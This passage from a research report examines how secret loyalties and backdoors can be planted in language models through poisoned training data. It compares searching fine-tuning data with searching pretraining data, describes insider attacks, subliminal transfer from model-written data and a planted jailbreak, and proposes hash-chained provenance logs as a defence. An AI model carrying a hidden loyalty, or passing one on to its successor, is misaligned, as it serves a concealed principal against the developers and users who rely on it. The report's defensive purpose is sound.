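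Poison in fine-tuning data is also followed by less training that could undo its effect, whereas fine-tuning removed most of the favouritism that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models. Lamerton and Roger measured their 70% on models that had no further training. A commercial model would usually go through preference tuning and reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, which might weaken the loyalty, as enough clean examples weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor. The stage closest to release therefore deserves the most careful search.

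### Whether a loyalty is easier to find

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that searching training data is more likely to reveal a secret loyalty than a simple backdoor. Teaching a general goal probably takes more examples than linking a phrase to a reply. The examples may also be easier to recognise, because they have to identify the principal and show the model acting on its behalf.

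In the discussion below the essay, a reader objects that a capable model already knows who the main states and companies are, what they want and how a secretly loyal agent would behave, so training might need very little data to switch this behaviour on. The essay's author agrees that the model has this knowledge, but replies that a lasting disposition to act on it is harder to instil. The gap between 60,237 conversations and 896 fits the author's view but only weakly supports it, because nobody has looked for the smallest number that works, and the loyalty in that study covered only one kind of situation.

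Suppose an openly taught loyalty does take a file of that size. Adding it to Tulu 3 would give a set of almost exactly 1 million examples, about 39,000 of them poisoned. A random sample of 100 would have a 98% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation. In the example corpus, the same 39,000 would be 1 in 255,000 documents, and the chance would fall to 0.04%. Someone who spent an hour or two reading a sample of the fine-tuning data could therefore expose such an attack.

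Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies vet post-training data enough. They think it probably gets less vetting than web text, because companies expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate the threat from their own insiders. This is their judgment, and they do not cite a survey of company practice.

### Insiders and model-written data

Even if fine-tuning data is easy to search, the case for searching it first would be weaker if attackers mostly used the web, as they probably would for some behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards.

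But outsiders have little control over the result, because they cannot tell which pages will pass the filters, which will end up in the training mix, or what the model will learn from them. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to a "spray and pray" operation. They are unsure whether such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated loyalty, which may require precise changes to behaviour. No published pretraining experiment has produced such a loyalty.

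Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so attackers usually need access to the company or one of its suppliers. Users have some influence through their ratings of answers. An insider may know how the filters work and may be able to add data after they have run. This makes fine-tuning the likelier route for a strong loyalty. It also makes the favourable figures above less reliable, because they assume that the searcher has the complete set and that the attacker has not prepared for the search.

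Model-written data creates a similar problem even without a disloyal employee. If a compromised model writes training examples for its successor, it may pass on a preference that nobody can see in the text. This transfer, called subliminal learning, works best between models with the same base, and developers often have good reason to use one of their own models to write the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend scrutinizing data especially closely when it was written by the model being trained.

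Some of the most influential material in post-training is outside the example files, such as a written set of principles that developers may use to generate examples or score answers. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that an attacker who changed such a document might instil a general goal without many poisoned examples. The essay treats this as an attack on infrastructure rather than as data poisoning. Such a change is easier to search for in one respect, because people can read a few pages of principles closely and compare them with an approved version.

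The developer should still search the fine-tuning data first, because reading it takes about one ten-thousandth of the compute needed for the corpus. Searching it gives a higher chance of finding poison per dollar, unless that search is less than one ten-thousandth as likely to succeed as a search of the corpus. Finding nothing in the fine-tuning data would not be a good reason to skip the corpus, especially if the suspected behaviour is mild favouritism that an outsider could have planted.

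Investigators may also need to search the two stages together. The same essay suggests that an attacker could prepare a behaviour in pretraining and bring it out in fine-tuning. Each part might then look harmless on its own.

### Records instead of reading

Developers can answer some questions about training data without judging its content, if they know where every example came from. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author presents as a rough research note, describes three levels of security:

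- Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits its trained models, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way.
- Under Plan B, it does not track the data.
- Under Plan C, it only audits the models.

In January 2026 the author suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C, where searching the training data may be pointless because an attacker could replace the deployed model with one trained on data that was never in the company's files. The author expects Plan B to be inadequate eventually and recommends Plan A for the long term. The author thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A before such attacks could become catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier.

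Perfect protection against tampering is hard, but a log can at least make tampering evident. The developer runs each document through a hash function, *H*, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the document changes. Each log entry contains a document's fingerprint, source and date. The program then computes a value for entry *n* from that entry and the value before it:

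*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Editing an old entry changes its value and every value after it, so an outside auditor who has kept a copy of the latest value can detect the edit. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for the example corpus would take 320 gigabytes, less than 1% of the text's size.

If the training program also records the fingerprint of everything it reads, the developer can compare the two lists. Any example that someone added without logging it will have no match. The comparison does not depend on what an example looks like, so it avoids the false alarms that overwhelm a content filter. It would work as well for 250 unlogged examples among 10 billion as for 250 among 1,000.

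Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person before a dataset changes, and a log of every filter and rewriting step. For model-written data, they want a record of which model produced each example. The developer should also keep the model's instructions. In the cat experiment, a reader could not find the problem in the numbers but would see it immediately in the teacher's instructions.

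Forethought suggests a stricter rule for data generated midway through a training run, because an attacker with access to the partly trained model might be able to design harmless-looking data that changes that particular model. The company could refuse to use any data generated mid-run unless it has tracked and vetted the data's origin, so nobody would need to recognise the poison.

Records also make content searches more useful. If a reader finds one suspicious example, the developer can pull out everything from the same contractor, account or generating model. If a supplier contributed 2,000 of a set's 1 million examples, one person could read all 2,000 in a week. If that supplier had planted all 250 poisoned examples, one in eight of the 2,000 would be poisoned.

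### What the records leave open

A log of the data is useful only if it describes the run that produced the deployed model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training is not exactly repeatable, so an auditor cannot check this just by repeating the run and comparing the results. Storing the model's full state and its data at every step would answer more questions, but they expect it to take an impractical amount of storage. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* describes a proof of concept that uses a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, to link the inputs of a fine-tuning run to the resulting model. The demonstration used fine-tuning in place of a full training run, so it does not show how well the approach would work for pretraining on thousands of processors.

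Data can be poisoned even if its log is complete and accurate. An authorised contractor can write disloyal examples and submit them in the normal way. If the log identifies the model that wrote an example, the developer still has to check whether that model was compromised, which can mean searching that model's training data too. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that executives can often override security controls. A log that executives control offers little protection against them, so there is good reason to give copies of its values to someone outside the company.

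For web text, the records can show only that a crawler collected a page from a given address on a given date and that nobody in the company changed it afterwards. If an attacker published an article before the crawl, its record would show nothing wrong. If the attacker posted a comment on someone else's page, the log would give the address of a site whose owner had no part in the attack.

A web address also doesn't reliably show who wrote the text. Most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found was on sites other than known government and news outlets, so a record of its address would not have revealed where it came from. If a developer starts from a public dataset, the developer's own log begins with the download, and any earlier history depends on the records that the dataset's makers kept.

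Logging web text is still worthwhile because it can rule out later tampering and preserve the dates and addresses needed to search for coordinated posting. But even after a developer has matched every fingerprint in the example corpus, any of the 10 billion documents could still contain poison that was already on the web.
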